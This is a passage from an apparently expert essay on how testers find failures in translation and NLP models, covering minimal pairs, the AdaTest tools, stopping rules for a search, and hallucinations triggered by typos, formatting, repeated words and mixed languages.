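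When two inputs differ in one place and only one of them fails, that difference caused the failure, at least in that sentence. When they differ in three places, the cause could be any one of the changes, any two together, or all three, which makes seven possible explanations (2^*k* − 1 for *k* changes). To find out which is right, the tester would have to run the six inputs that contain only one or two of the changes.

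Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, give examples of both sorts of change. Their participants tested a commercial sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. One participant wrote four complaints in turn. The classifier's confidence that the text was positive, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0 for "This is not good", 0.28 for a complaint about pizza, 0.6 for "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

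The search found a bad failure, since the classifier ended up labelling a complaint as praise with 0.94 confidence. But the last step changed the food, made the verb plural and added "very", so the series doesn't show which of these changes raised the confidence from 0.6.

Another pair from the same study is much more useful to a developer. The classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral. Only the tense differs, so the developer knows to investigate tense, and the tester can try the same change with "love" and "enjoy".

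Even a clean pair can mislead, because some LLMs translate the same sentence differently on different runs. A tester should run the original again before concluding that a change caused the improvement. A single pair also shows a cause in only one sentence, which is why the tester in the illustration tried "half ten".

Adding difficulty can still reveal how bad the output gets, and some failures may need two or three difficulties at once. People also naturally add difficulty when asked to break a system. But to test a guess about which phrase triggered an error, they have to change that phrase alone. Zouhar and colleagues describe practitioners trying to provoke a larger failure, and don't record whether any of them then went back to check the cause.

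### AdaTest: taking turns with a language model

Writing variations by hand is slow, so Ribeiro and Lundberg built AdaTest, a tool that gives most of the writing to an LLM. The user starts with a few tests on one topic. Each test pairs an input with an expectation, for example that a classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. AdaTest then puts several tests, seven by default, into a prompt for the LLM, GPT-3. It usually places those closest to failing at the end, where they have the most influence. GPT-3 typically writes 25 to 150 similar tests. AdaTest runs them all and shows the user the few that fail or come closest to failing. The user keeps the good ones, which AdaTest includes in later prompts.

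The user's main role is to reject bad tests. For example, GPT-3 proposed a test that said "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative, although the sentence is clearly negative.

Ribeiro and Lundberg first tried AdaTest with ten people who had a background in machine learning and language technology. The participants tested the sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model, in eight-minute tasks. Every task began with four tests that the model passed. With AdaTest, participants found about five times as many failures per minute as with CheckList, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates.

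The gain was about tenfold for 24 people with no technical background, who looked for acceptable political statements that a moderation system would label toxic. This comparison is less fair because each person worked unaided for five minutes before using AdaTest for ten, and so had already practiced. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

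They also asked one bilingual speaker to look for wrong genders in English-to-Portuguese translations. The tester split 20 minutes between the two methods and found four errors by hand and 32 with AdaTest. The handwritten sentences combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, nearly all about relatives and their jobs, such as "My mom is a doctor". The errors found with AdaTest covered 30 subjects and 27 predicates, including "The woman with the red dress is my best friend". One person is very little evidence, but the result fits the larger studies.

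The experiments can't show how much of this came from repeated modification, because AdaTest users also got far more inputs to choose from. A comparison with older tests gives somewhat better evidence for modification. The CheckList suite had already tested the same classifier on some of the same topics, using sentences built from templates, and found error rates of 4% on a test that included clearly positive sentences and 0% on negated ones. Participants who kept varying their sentences still found many failures in both areas, so a low error rate on template sentences can evidently leave many failures undiscovered. For example, the classifier labelled "Everything was freaking sensational" as negative and "I couldn't wait to leave" as positive.

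### Watching people use AdaTest++

AdaTest users had little control over what GPT-3 suggested. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaTest++, which adds a diagram of the topics covered so far, with the passes and failures in each, and a box where users can describe in plain language the tests they want. The paper reports two think-aloud studies of the tool.

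In one study, six researchers with more than seven years' experience studying the social effects of algorithms tested a sentiment classifier, using two main strategies. The first was to start from what they already knew. For example, one researcher, E2, recalled research showing that models handle negation badly. The second was to form hypotheses from failures they had just seen. When the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, E2 guessed that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.

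The tester uses that guess about the cause to decide what to type next. Rastogi and colleagues saw all six experts test hypotheses about failures. The translation practitioners also started with known difficulties and then followed up on errors. The two groups worked on different systems, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to the seven people in machine translation.

In the other study, six employees of a large technology company used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for biased judgments by a commercial sentiment classifier, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering program built on GPT-3. The averages per person were:

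| | Sentiment classifier | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tests saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passing tests saved | 24 | 21.3 |
| Tests marked "not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Failing tests that the user wrote unaided | 5.6 | 7.3 |

Rastogi and colleagues report an overall rate of 0.83 failures per minute, compared with 0.6 to 2 in the AdaTest experiments. These numbers don't show whether the additions helped, because the study had no comparison group and the AdaTest participants had the easier task of working on a specific topic. Rastogi and colleagues' own participants did explore widely, creating 27 topics of their own, only two of which overlapped.

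One participant, U5, suspected that the question-answering program couldn't do arithmetic and kept adding "+ 5" to the same sum until the program failed. Because each step is the same, this method can show roughly how long a sum the program can handle, but not whether it fails because of the number of steps or the size of the total.

U5 and another participant, U1, did not save the arithmetic questions that the program got right, which would have shown where the failures began. Rastogi and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the habit of collecting evidence for what one already believes. They saw it again in U4, who asked the tool for sentences showing bias against Mormons but never for neutral sentences about Mormons. Without those, U4 couldn't tell whether the classifier was reacting to the bias or to the word "Mormons". Participants also had trouble deciding when they had tested a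 hypothesis enough to move on.

### Later tools

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 made mistakes that current models don't. The best recent evidence comes from Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* They gave 71 students from one university course 12 minutes to find failures in a shopping assistant built on Gemini 2.5 without AI help, and 12 minutes with it. About half had the help first. The AI suggested inputs, flagged possible failures and drafted the students' reports.

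With help, the average success rate per input rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 found nothing with or without it. Students also tried more kinds of attack with help, an average of 3.3 instead of 2.5. The help came as a package, so better suggestions may not explain the whole gain. Students sent only about 3.5 inputs each without help and 4.4 with it, so the study is better evidence about finding a direction than about persisting with one.

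Six students said that the suggested examples had influenced or limited what they wrote afterwards, and one noticed that they had begun to copy the examples' style. The copying may not have hurt their results, since inputs that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted session, against 4.4% in the unaided one. Park and colleagues rightly warn that this difference doesn't prove the students had learned anything.

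*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a related workflow in which people who build LLM applications extend their test sets while revising the model's instructions. Participants in a lab study produced larger test sets this way than with a baseline method, though a larger test set may contain many versions of the same failure.

### How long to continue when nothing goes wrong

Often practitioners find no small error to build on. When a direction produced nothing, I1 and I5 gave up after one or two inputs, I4 after five, and I2, I3 and I6 after ten. Zouhar and colleagues chose ten steps for their program MT-breaker, but nothing in the interviews suggests that ten works better than two.

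Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an idea of what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that a direction hides a failure at all, and *q* the chance that one try reveals the failure if it is there. After *n* tries without an error, the chance that the direction still hides a failure is

$$\frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n + (1-p)}$$

As an illustration, take *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2:

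| Tries without an error | Chance that a failure is still there | Chance that the next try reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 39% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% |

If a tester types two dates and gets two good translations, there is still a 39% chance, based on these numbers, that the system can't handle dates, so it would be hasty to conclude that it can.

The tester may still have been right to leave. A new direction with the same *p* and *q* has a 10% chance of producing a failure on its first try, while the old direction's chance drops to 8.9% after one empty try. If new directions took no effort to start and were all equally promising, the best policy would be to abandon each one after a single empty try, which is even sooner than I1 and I5 give up.

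But thinking of a new direction does take time. Suppose it takes as long as *c* tries, and the tester leaves a direction after finding a failure or after *n* tries, whichever comes first. The number of failures found per unit of time is then

$$\frac{p\,[1-(1-q)^n]}{c + (1-p)\,n + p\,[1-(1-q)^n]/q}$$

The top line is the chance that a direction yields a failure within *n* tries. The bottom line is the time it takes to think of the direction plus the average number of tries. With *p* and *q* as before, the number of failures found in the time of 100 tries is:

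| Time to think of a new direction | Leave after 2 | Leave after 5 | Leave after 10 | Best point to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1 |
| As long as 3 tries | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 6 |
| As long as 10 tries | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 9 |

So the practitioners' habits could all be sensible. Someone with a long list of ideas should move on quickly, while someone who struggles to think of the next one should stay longer with the current one. Leaving somewhat too early or too late also makes little difference. If coming up with a new idea takes as long as three tries, someone who leaves after ten tries finds only about 7% fewer failures than someone who leaves after six.

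The model makes the strong assumption that every try is independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, ten sentences that differ only in the name of a city will probably all pass or all fail, so testing all ten teaches the tester little more than testing one. Testers also tend to try their best ideas first, so later tries are less likely to succeed, though a tester who learns from each output may improve. Finally, the model assumes that the tester recognizes a failure on sight.

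The result also depends heavily on *q*. In Park and colleagues' study, about 4% of the unaided students' inputs succeeded. If half of their directions hid a failure, *q* would be about 8% in those directions. After ten tries without finding a failure, there would still be a 30% chance that the direction hid one.

Some of the interview study's researchers have since tested stopping rules on a much larger scale. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tried to find which of about 3,000 topics are hardest to translate. They treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among many slot machines without knowing what each one pays. On each try, their program found a text on one topic, had three systems translate it into four languages and scored the results automatically.

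Their best method sometimes picks a random topic it has not yet tried, and otherwise returns to the topic with the worst average translations so far. A cap limits the number of tries per topic. After 4,500 tries, fewer than two per topic on average, the average difficulty of the ten topics it had chosen was within 0.1 points of that of the true ten hardest. A version without a cap, which first tried every topic and then always picked the hardest so far, got stuck on a topic that was hard but not the hardest.

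This favours brief looks at many topics, much as I1 and I5 work. But the program had a ready-made list of topics, so trying a new direction took almost no effort, and each try produced a graded score instead of a pass or a fail. The situation of a person with an afternoon and no list is closer to the lower rows of the table.

Xu and colleagues also tried estimating a topic's difficulty from topics with similar keywords, but this didn't improve the search. So a tester who gives up on property law after two good translations shouldn't assume criminal law will be easy too. Few people would have guessed that the hardest topic the researchers found was the difference between a prison and a jail.

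### Ten versions of one fault

A tester who persists after an error may end up with many versions of the same failure. Four of the five inputs about "half seven" fail, all for the same reason. Ribeiro and Lundberg therefore removed near-duplicates before counting, and Xu and colleagues capped the tries per topic so that their program wouldn't waste its budget on one topic.

Zouhar and colleagues have some evidence that repeated modification needn't narrow the range of errors. They used an LLM to label the kinds of error in translations of 100 texts from WMT24, before and after MT-breaker modified the texts. The average number of kinds was 23.5 before and 23.8 after. However, MT-breaker started from 100 different texts and kept only the hardest version of each, so the variety could have come from the starting texts. The averages don't measure the variety of errors found by changing one sentence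 ten times, which is the case the objection concerns.

A better reply is that testers need several versions of a failure to identify it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *ProbeLLM* by distinguishing failure modes from failure cases, which are single inputs that a model gets wrong. Their program searches for failures in LLMs by dividing its tries between new topics and small changes to inputs already tested. To work out what a group of failures has in common, it pairs some of them with the most similar input that the model got right. In the illustration, "half past seven" was such an input.

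They also suggest a way to value a collection of failures, which sets a limit on how much persistence is worth:

$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min(n_k, m)$$

*K* is the number of failure modes found, *n_k* is the number of failures that belong to mode *k*, and *m* is the most that any one mode can contribute. If *m* is 5, ten failures in one mode count as 5, while five failures in each of two modes count as 10. Once a mode reaches *m*, the tester gains only by finding failures in other modes.

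Across 12 models and five test sets, between 18% and 73% of the program's tries were small changes. Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between that proportion and the share of inputs that failed. The search also found varied failures. Those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell into 11 groups averaging about 14 members, whereas the same model's failures on existing test sets formed two groups averaging 114. The grouping was automatic and none of the test sets involved translation, so these results are only indirect support for testers who work by hand.

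The objection holds for a tester who merely collects failures. By trying "half eight" and "half nine" after "half seven", the tester would collect more failures but learn little. "Half seven in the evening" would be a better next input, because a correct translation would narrow down the fault and another wrong one would show that the extra context doesn't help.

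## Malformed, repetitive and mixed-language input

Six of the seven practitioners whom Zouhar and colleagues interviewed also tried text that breaks the ordinary rules of writing or mixes languages. They wanted to trigger unexpected behaviour such as hallucinations.

| Kind of input | Who tried it | Number out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formatting | I3, I4, I5, I6, I7 | 5 |
| Mixed or wrong language | I2, I5, I6, I7 | 4 |
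| Repeated words | I5, I6, I7 | 3 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | I5, I6 | 2 |
| Random characters | I5, I6 | 2 |

I5 and I6 tried all five kinds and account for 10 of the 16 entries. I2 tried only mixed or wrong-language text, I3 and I4 tried only wrong formatting, and I1 is not on the list. Zouhar and colleagues give no examples of these inputs and don't say how the system translated them, so evidence of their effects has to come from other research.

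### Two classes of hallucination

Researchers divide translation hallucinations by the input that produced them. Natural hallucinations occur on ordinary, unaltered text. Hallucinations under perturbation occur when a small change to the source, such as a misspelling, makes the translation far worse than the translation of the original. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) use this division in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* and also sort natural hallucinations by their output. Detached hallucinations are mostly fluent but have little or nothing to do with the source, while oscillatory ones repeat words or phrases over and over.

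There is no standard set of categories, as *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) points out, and LLMs have made the older ones less adequate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, propose four types for LLM translators, with these examples:

| Type | Source and target language | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Untranslated | "me: tbh i liked you blah blah blah", into Chinese | A tidier version in English |
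| Wrong language | A line about small arms with two dates, into Japanese | A Chinese translation |
| Invented addition | "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs", into Chinese | A translation that adds where the box came from, the shopping site Tmall |
| Repetition | A sentence about a hotel, into Chinese | A correct translation, then the character 贸 again and again |

This definition is much wider than "detached from the source". The Chinese line about small arms has the right content but is in the wrong language. Some researchers count such cases as hallucinations and others don't, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

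### A detection rule and an example

Hallucinations under perturbation are easier to detect automatically, because the translation of the unaltered sentence provides a comparison. Lee and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, use a later version with three conditions:

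$$\mathrm{BLEU}(y, y') > 0.3 \qquad \mathrm{BLEU}(y', \tilde{y}) < 0.03 \qquad \mathrm{BLEU}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) < 0.5$$

BLEU measures the overlap in words and short word sequences between two texts, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. Here *y* is a human translation of the original source, *y′* is the system's translation of that source, *x̃* is the altered source and *ỹ* is the system's translation of it. The first condition requires a reasonable translation of the original. The second requires the new translation to have almost nothing in common with the old one, and the third excludes cases where the system just copied its input.

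One of their English sources begins "Republicans Abroad are not running a similar election". The system translated the whole passage sensibly into Chinese. The researchers then deleted five letters, so that it began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election", and the system produced a Chinese sentence about an administrator's right to keep or delete comments. The rule counts this output as a hallucination. The first translation was good enough to meet the first condition, and the two Chinese texts meet the second because they share hardly more than a grammatical particle and a full stop. The new output also can't be a copy of the source, because it is in Chinese.

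Guerreiro and colleagues adapted the rule to compare several systems. They scored translations with a variant of BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, and kept only the sentences on which every system scored above 9. They then altered the 20% of these with the highest average scores and counted a hallucination whenever the new translation scored below 3.

Neither version directly checks whether the output is detached from the source. If a system replied that it could not translate the altered sentence, the reply would share no words with the earlier translation, so it would count as a hallucination. The rules also don't help a tester who types random characters, because there is no original sentence with a good translation to compare against.

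### Does the output depend less on the source?

A translation system produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the source and on the output so far. One proposed explanation of hallucination is that the output comes to depend too little on the source, so the system in effect continues its own text. Voita and colleagues found signs of this in 2021, but they had forced the system to continue from random opening words. Xu and colleagues tested the idea on hallucinations that systems produced without being forced.

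They started with 50,000 English–Chinese sentence pairs from the system's training data and altered the English in three ways. They deleted letters at random, capitalized the first letters of random words, or inserted a random token at the start of the sentence. Their rule found 623 hallucinations after misspellings, 270 after capitalization and 1,307 after insertions. They then used a method called layerwise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and gives every earlier token a share of the responsibility for the next one. At each step *t*, the shares add up to 1:

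$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

The first sum is the contribution of the source tokens *x*, and the second is the contribution of the output tokens *y* generated so far. If the explanation were right, the first sum would be smaller in hallucinations, but it was slightly larger, by about 0.1.

Two other patterns did appear. A smaller share of the source tokens made a large contribution, and these tended to be near the start of the sentence. The distribution of contributions also stayed almost the same from one step to the next, whereas in a normal translation different source words matter at different points. In the example about Republicans, the same few words dominated at nearly every step.

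The researchers measured the second pattern by comparing the contributions in neighbouring stretches of output. On average, looping hallucinations were 3.16 standard deviations more static than the normal translations, and fluent hallucinations were 2.16. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used whichever of three window sizes gave the highest value for each translation.

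The pattern nevertheless held on new data. Xu and colleagues trained a small detector on artificially produced cases and tested it on natural hallucinations that bilingual people had identified. The detector scored a hallucination higher than another translation 91.4% of the time for German to English and 96.5% for English to Chinese. Without the measure of staticity, these figures fell to 76.6% and 80.0%.

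The original explanation may still be right for some natural hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues found them with ALTI+, a tool that looks for translations to which the source contributed unusually little, and they cite work in which its scores separated human-labelled detached hallucinations from other translations. But cases selected for low source contribution aren't independent evidence that low contribution causes hallucination. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) acknowledges a related problem with its own collection of hallucinations. Professional translators judged the output to be detached from the source, but this doesn't establish that the model was detached from the source when it generated that output.

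All these studies tested systems trained only to translate. An LLM receives the source text in a prompt that also contains instructions, so it could produce the same symptom for different reasons.

### Misspelled and ungrammatical sentences

Misspellings do damage partly because systems split words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a misspelled word usually breaks into more pieces, and less familiar ones. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that GPT-3.5 used an average of 1.24 pieces per English word in clean text and 2.23 when letters were replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard.

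Newer systems cope with this much better than older ones. Peters and Martins put one type of typing error into 10% to 100% of the words in a test set and estimated how many points each system would lose on COMET, an automatic quality score, if every word contained the error. These are their results for English to German:

| System | Two letters swapped | Letter missing | Letter doubled | Neighbouring key |
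|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS, trained on one language pair | 73.6 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 74.1 |
| NLLB, trained on 202 languages | 22.5 | 22.1 | 3.7 | 26.2 |
| Tower, an LLM adapted for translation | 19.4 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5, a general LLM | 3.9 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 8.2 |

OPUS scored 84.6 and GPT-3.5 scored 88.5 on clean text, so the ordinary test revealed little of the difference. The result also varies by language, and GPT-3.5 lost 20.9 points on text with swapped letters when translating from Korean to English.

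More recent models still have trouble with typos. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open LLMs with a program that imitates human typing errors. It uses each language's keyboard layout, makes more errors in longer words, and swaps two letters only if different hands would type them. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, the average translation score fell from 35.4 with one typo per ten words to 29.7 with seven. With cruder typos that ignored the keyboard, it fell about twice as far, from 35.5 to 24.2.

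Testing with randomly scrambled letters makes a system look worse than it would on a real person's typing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training data contained similar ones. They also found that typos affected Gemma models less when translating from English than into English, so testers have reason to try misspellings in other languages.

Neither study counted hallucinations, so an average drop of five points could mean that every translation got slightly worse or that a few became absurd. Reading for fluency won't show which happened, because Peters and Martins found that GPT-3.5 and NLLB kept producing fluent English from French text as the number of swapped letters in it increased.

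A program can create typos by deleting letters from thousands of sentences, but it can't as easily imitate the missing verbs and unfinished clauses of a hurried message. This is probably why researchers know much more about typos than about the ungrammatical sentences that I5 and I6 tried.

### Wrong formatting

Five of the seven practitioners tried wrong formatting, which can leave every word intact, and fewer tried any other kind of malformed input. Xu and colleagues cite a German legal sentence, written entirely in capitals, about a person's right to choose an occupation and a place of training. Their system's English translation ended "EXTRAINING OR EMPLOYMENT OR EMPLOYMENT WILL BE LIABLE". This is a natural hallucination, because nobody had altered the sentence to provoke an error. The capitals are a likely cause, but a tester would need to run the same sentence with standard capitalization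 to find out.

Some evidence suggests that formatting affects LLMs too. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), researchers read hallucinated translations from English into five languages and noticed that many of the sources contained quotation marks, web addresses or online handles, or words in capitals. When they tested these impressions statistically, quotation marks were clearly associated with hallucination in three languages, capitals in two, and addresses or handles in one.

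The same research suggests that these features don't trigger hallucinations in every language. Of the 202 English sources that led to hallucinations in Czech, no more than 17 did so in any one of the other languages.

### Repeated words

Repeated words produced the best-known translation hallucinations. In the summer of 2018, Reddit users noticed that Google Translate turned repeated words into religious-sounding English. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori gave a message that began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and then predicted the return of Jesus. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, described similar results from Hawaiian. In Somali, repeating "ag" produced references to "the sons of Gershon", who appear in the Old Testament.

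Alexander Rush, a researcher at Harvard, told Motherboard that such a system learns from examples that nearly all look like human language. When the input is very unlike those examples, the system's best output may be fluent but entirely unrelated to the input. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies suggested that the output was religious because the Bible is one of the few translated texts that exist in Maori, Hawaiian or Somali. Google declined to say whether it had trained the system on religious texts, so his explanation remained a good guess.

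Google's translation of the example disappeared after Motherboard sent it to the company. Individual examples often stopped working, but Language Log's *More Google Translate hallucinations on YouTube* (2018) attributed this to continued training, which produced different hallucinations. It reported no sign that Google had begun to detect nonsense.

Repetition in the output is a separate problem that can occur even when the source has none. The hotel sentence that led to an endless string of 贸 was ordinary. A common test for such loops counts how often the most frequent four-word sequence occurs in the translation, then subtracts the count for the most frequent four-word sequence in the source. Guerreiro and colleagues treat a difference of two or more as a sign of a loop.

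This test works badly on repeated input. "Dog" typed 19 times contains 16 overlapping four-word sequences, all identical. If the translation also repeats one word 19 times, the difference is 0 and the test correctly finds no loop. If the translation is a prophecy in which no sequence occurs twice, the difference is 1 − 16 = −15, and the test misses the error. The tester has to read the output or use another method to catch it.

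In 2025, *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations* found a substantial number of loops in LLM output, although ChatGPT had produced none in the 2023 perturbation experiments by Guerreiro and colleagues. Both teams used whole sentences as input, so their results don't show how an LLM handles one word typed 19 times.

### Mixed and wrong languages

Mixed-language text is the least artificial of the five kinds, since bilingual people often change language in the middle of a sentence. It is hard to translate because the system must decide which language each word belongs to. For example, if someone writes "Don't touch that, das ist Gift" and wants it in French, the system must recognize *Gift* as the German word for "poison". A system that treats the word as English would produce *cadeau* ("present"), and the French reader would not learn that the thing is poisonous.

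The correct output for mixed-language input isn't always obvious. If a novelist switches from English to Spanish for a line of dialogue, a German translation might keep the Spanish, but someone translating a text message that mixes the two languages would want all of it in German. A tester should decide which is right before looking at the system's output.

Recent evidence comes mostly from tasks other than translation. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) introduces a set of questions in 16 mixed-language varieties, some in both their original script and Latin letters. The researchers found that LLMs still had difficulty reasoning about mixed-language text and writing it. A model that misunderstands a mixed-language question would presumably mistranslate it too, but the study didn't test translation.

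Wu and colleagues provide better evidence on output in the wrong language, although all their sources were in English. Wrong-language output made up 69.2% of the confirmed hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and 66.8% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The systems tended to confuse similar languages. When asked for Portuguese, they often wrote Spanish, and when asked for Japanese, they often wrote Chinese, which shares many characters with it. Confusion was much less common with Korean, which has its own script. A tester trying to provoke this failure might therefore do better to mix Portuguese with Spanish than with Korean.

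Another technique is to give the system a source in a different language from the one it expects. People who asked Google Translate to translate repetitions of "dog" from Maori combined this with repetition, since "dog" is an English word. An LLM's response to such a request can point out the problem, but it may also report a problem when there is none. During the perturbation experiments, ChatGPT's reply to one ordinary request was that the sentence was in English, so "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese".

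### Random characters

Very little research covers strings of random characters. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that inserting one random token at the start of a sentence led to more than twice as many hallucinations as misspelling did. But the rest of each sentence was intact, so the system still had meaningful text to translate.

Copying the input is arguably the best translation of a string such as "xqzt vvop", but it is a failure when the input is a real sentence. For this reason, when Wu and colleagues looked for untranslated output, they told their LLM judges that unchanged text could be acceptable, for example if it was a brand name.

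Motherboard's last example falls between random characters and wrong formatting. Someone set Google Translate's source language to Somali and entered the English question "w hy ar e th e tran stla tions so wei rd". It returned "It is a great way to make it so much better." A person can read the question despite the misplaced spaces, so the example shows a failure to recover meaning, which random letters could not have shown.

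### How often translators hallucinate

The most detailed early figures come from Guerreiro and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT and M2M, a family of systems trained to translate between 100 languages. They grouped languages by how much training text exists for them. The table gives average hallucination rates:

| System and type of input | Little training text | Moderate amount | Large amount |
|---|---|---|---|
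| Smallest M2M, altered text | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| Largest M2M, altered text | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, altered text | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |
| Smallest M2M, ordinary text | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| Largest M2M, ordinary text | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0% |

The figures suggest that the language mattered a great deal. Misspellings rarely caused hallucinations in languages with plenty of training text, while even ordinary sentences often did in languages with little. The figures don't show that altering a sentence makes hallucination less likely, because the researchers altered only sentences that all the systems had already translated well and used different detection methods for the two halves of the table.

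Most of ChatGPT's hallucinations went away when it translated the same sentence again. This is another reason to rerun an input and to report how many of the attempts failed.

By 2025, leading LLMs hardly ever hallucinated on the older test sets, so Wu and colleagues searched for new cases. They had four LLMs translate about four million English texts into 11 widely used languages. Professional linguists checked a translation only if at least two of three LLM judges suspected a hallucination. The linguists confirmed 5,435 cases among 16 million translations, or about one in 3,000. The true number could be higher, because the linguists never saw cases that the judges missed. The rate was highest for texts of under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. It fell as texts got longer, then rose again for long texts. A short text gives a system little context, which may help explain why a few odd words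 can easily make it fail.

They then tested 17 LLMs on the 5,435 sources. Hallucination rates ranged from 33.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 84.0% for Seed-X-PPO-7B. Each source was chosen because it had already made at least one model hallucinate, so these rates don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

The rates are far higher in languages and dialects with little training text. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five LLMs on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, which the researchers treat as a dialect. People found hallucinated or inconsistent content in about 15% to 17% of the translations with standard prompts, and in 12.6% to 13.8% with prompts that included guidance on the dialect.

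*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined LLM translations into English from languages including Dinka and Kanuri. Hallucinations were common, and for medical conversations the entire output was often invented. Some of it was on topic but unrelated to the source sentence, and some included racist, sexist or violent content. Many of the hallucinations had religious themes, like the prophecies from Maori and Somali eight years earlier, but this time the sources were real sentences.

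That seems to me too easy to dismiss as coincidence.

Rush's 2018 explanation fits both cases, because a sentence in Dinka and a string of repeated words are each unlike nearly all the training data.

LLM hallucinations can also be harder to notice than the older kind. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) points out that the output may be only partly detached from the source, like the accurate sentence about a Sky box with Tmall added. To support better detectors, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HAT*, released 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators had marked the hallucinated passages.

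### Does nonsense deserve nonsense?

A Google spokesperson told Motherboard that the prophecies came from "inputting nonsense into the system, to which nonsense is generated". This is a reasonable objection to much of what I5 and I6 did. If an input has no meaning, no translation of it can be wrong in the usual sense, and a developer who spends a week on repetitions of the word "dog" could have spent it on idioms. The Last Translation Benchmark has a rule about the realism of its inputs. Zouhar and colleagues limited their own program to grammatical edits, partly because automatic quality scores may be unreliable on anything else.

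One reply is that users do type broken and mixed text, which is true but supports some of the practitioners' inputs much better than others. *MTNT* (2018) introduced a test set of real, untidy social media text. According to *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), this text differs from edited text mainly in its new words and names, terms from other languages, unusual grammar and emoticons, and misspellings are not especially common. Mixed languages, odd formatting and loose grammar are therefore fair tests of a system that the public will use. Repetitive input such as "dog" typed 19 times is harder to justify this way, because hardly anyone needs it translated.

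Artificial inputs can still teach researchers about real failures. Xu and colleagues trained a detector on deliberately damaged sentences, and it also recognized natural hallucinations, so the two kinds of failure evidently have something in common inside the system. But the damaged sentences were made from real ones, so the result may not extend to random characters.

The better argument for testing systems on meaningless input is that some responses to it are worse than others. A system can copy the input, say that it can't translate it, or produce a fluent invention. The first two show the user that something has gone wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the source language can't tell that the third is invented. The person who typed "dog" 19 times knew the prophecy was false, but someone reading the translation of a badly scanned letter or a faulty speech transcript may never see the source.

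A tester can therefore score the response to nonsense by whether it reveals the problem, without deciding what the nonsense means. But a system that refuses too readily would fail people whose writing is merely untidy, and ChatGPT's refusal to translate an English sentence into Vietnamese shows that this can happen. To check for both faults, a tester could pair each meaningless string with a badly typed but readable message. A good system would translate the message and decline to invent a meaning for the string.

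## Turning a find into a test that others can check

A tester who knows German can see that *halb sieben* (6:30) is the wrong translation of the British "half seven" (7:30), but anyone who doesn't read German has to take the tester's word for it. Before other people can use the find, the tester has to show that the translation is wrong, that the error would matter to a reader, and that a correct translation exists. The last requirement matters because if a pun has no equivalent in Czech, a bad Czech translation proves little, since a professional translator would have failed too.

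Challenge sets already dealt with part of the problem by testing one difficulty per sentence. In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017), Isabelle, Cherry and Foster supplied a human translation of every sentence but told their judges to ignore how closely a system's output resembled it. An output passed if at least two judges thought it had overcome the difficulty. For the later French-to-English set, Isabelle and Kuhn judged the output themselves. They called this "not optimal" and released all their data so that readers could disagree. With either set, somebody has to read and judge each new system's output.

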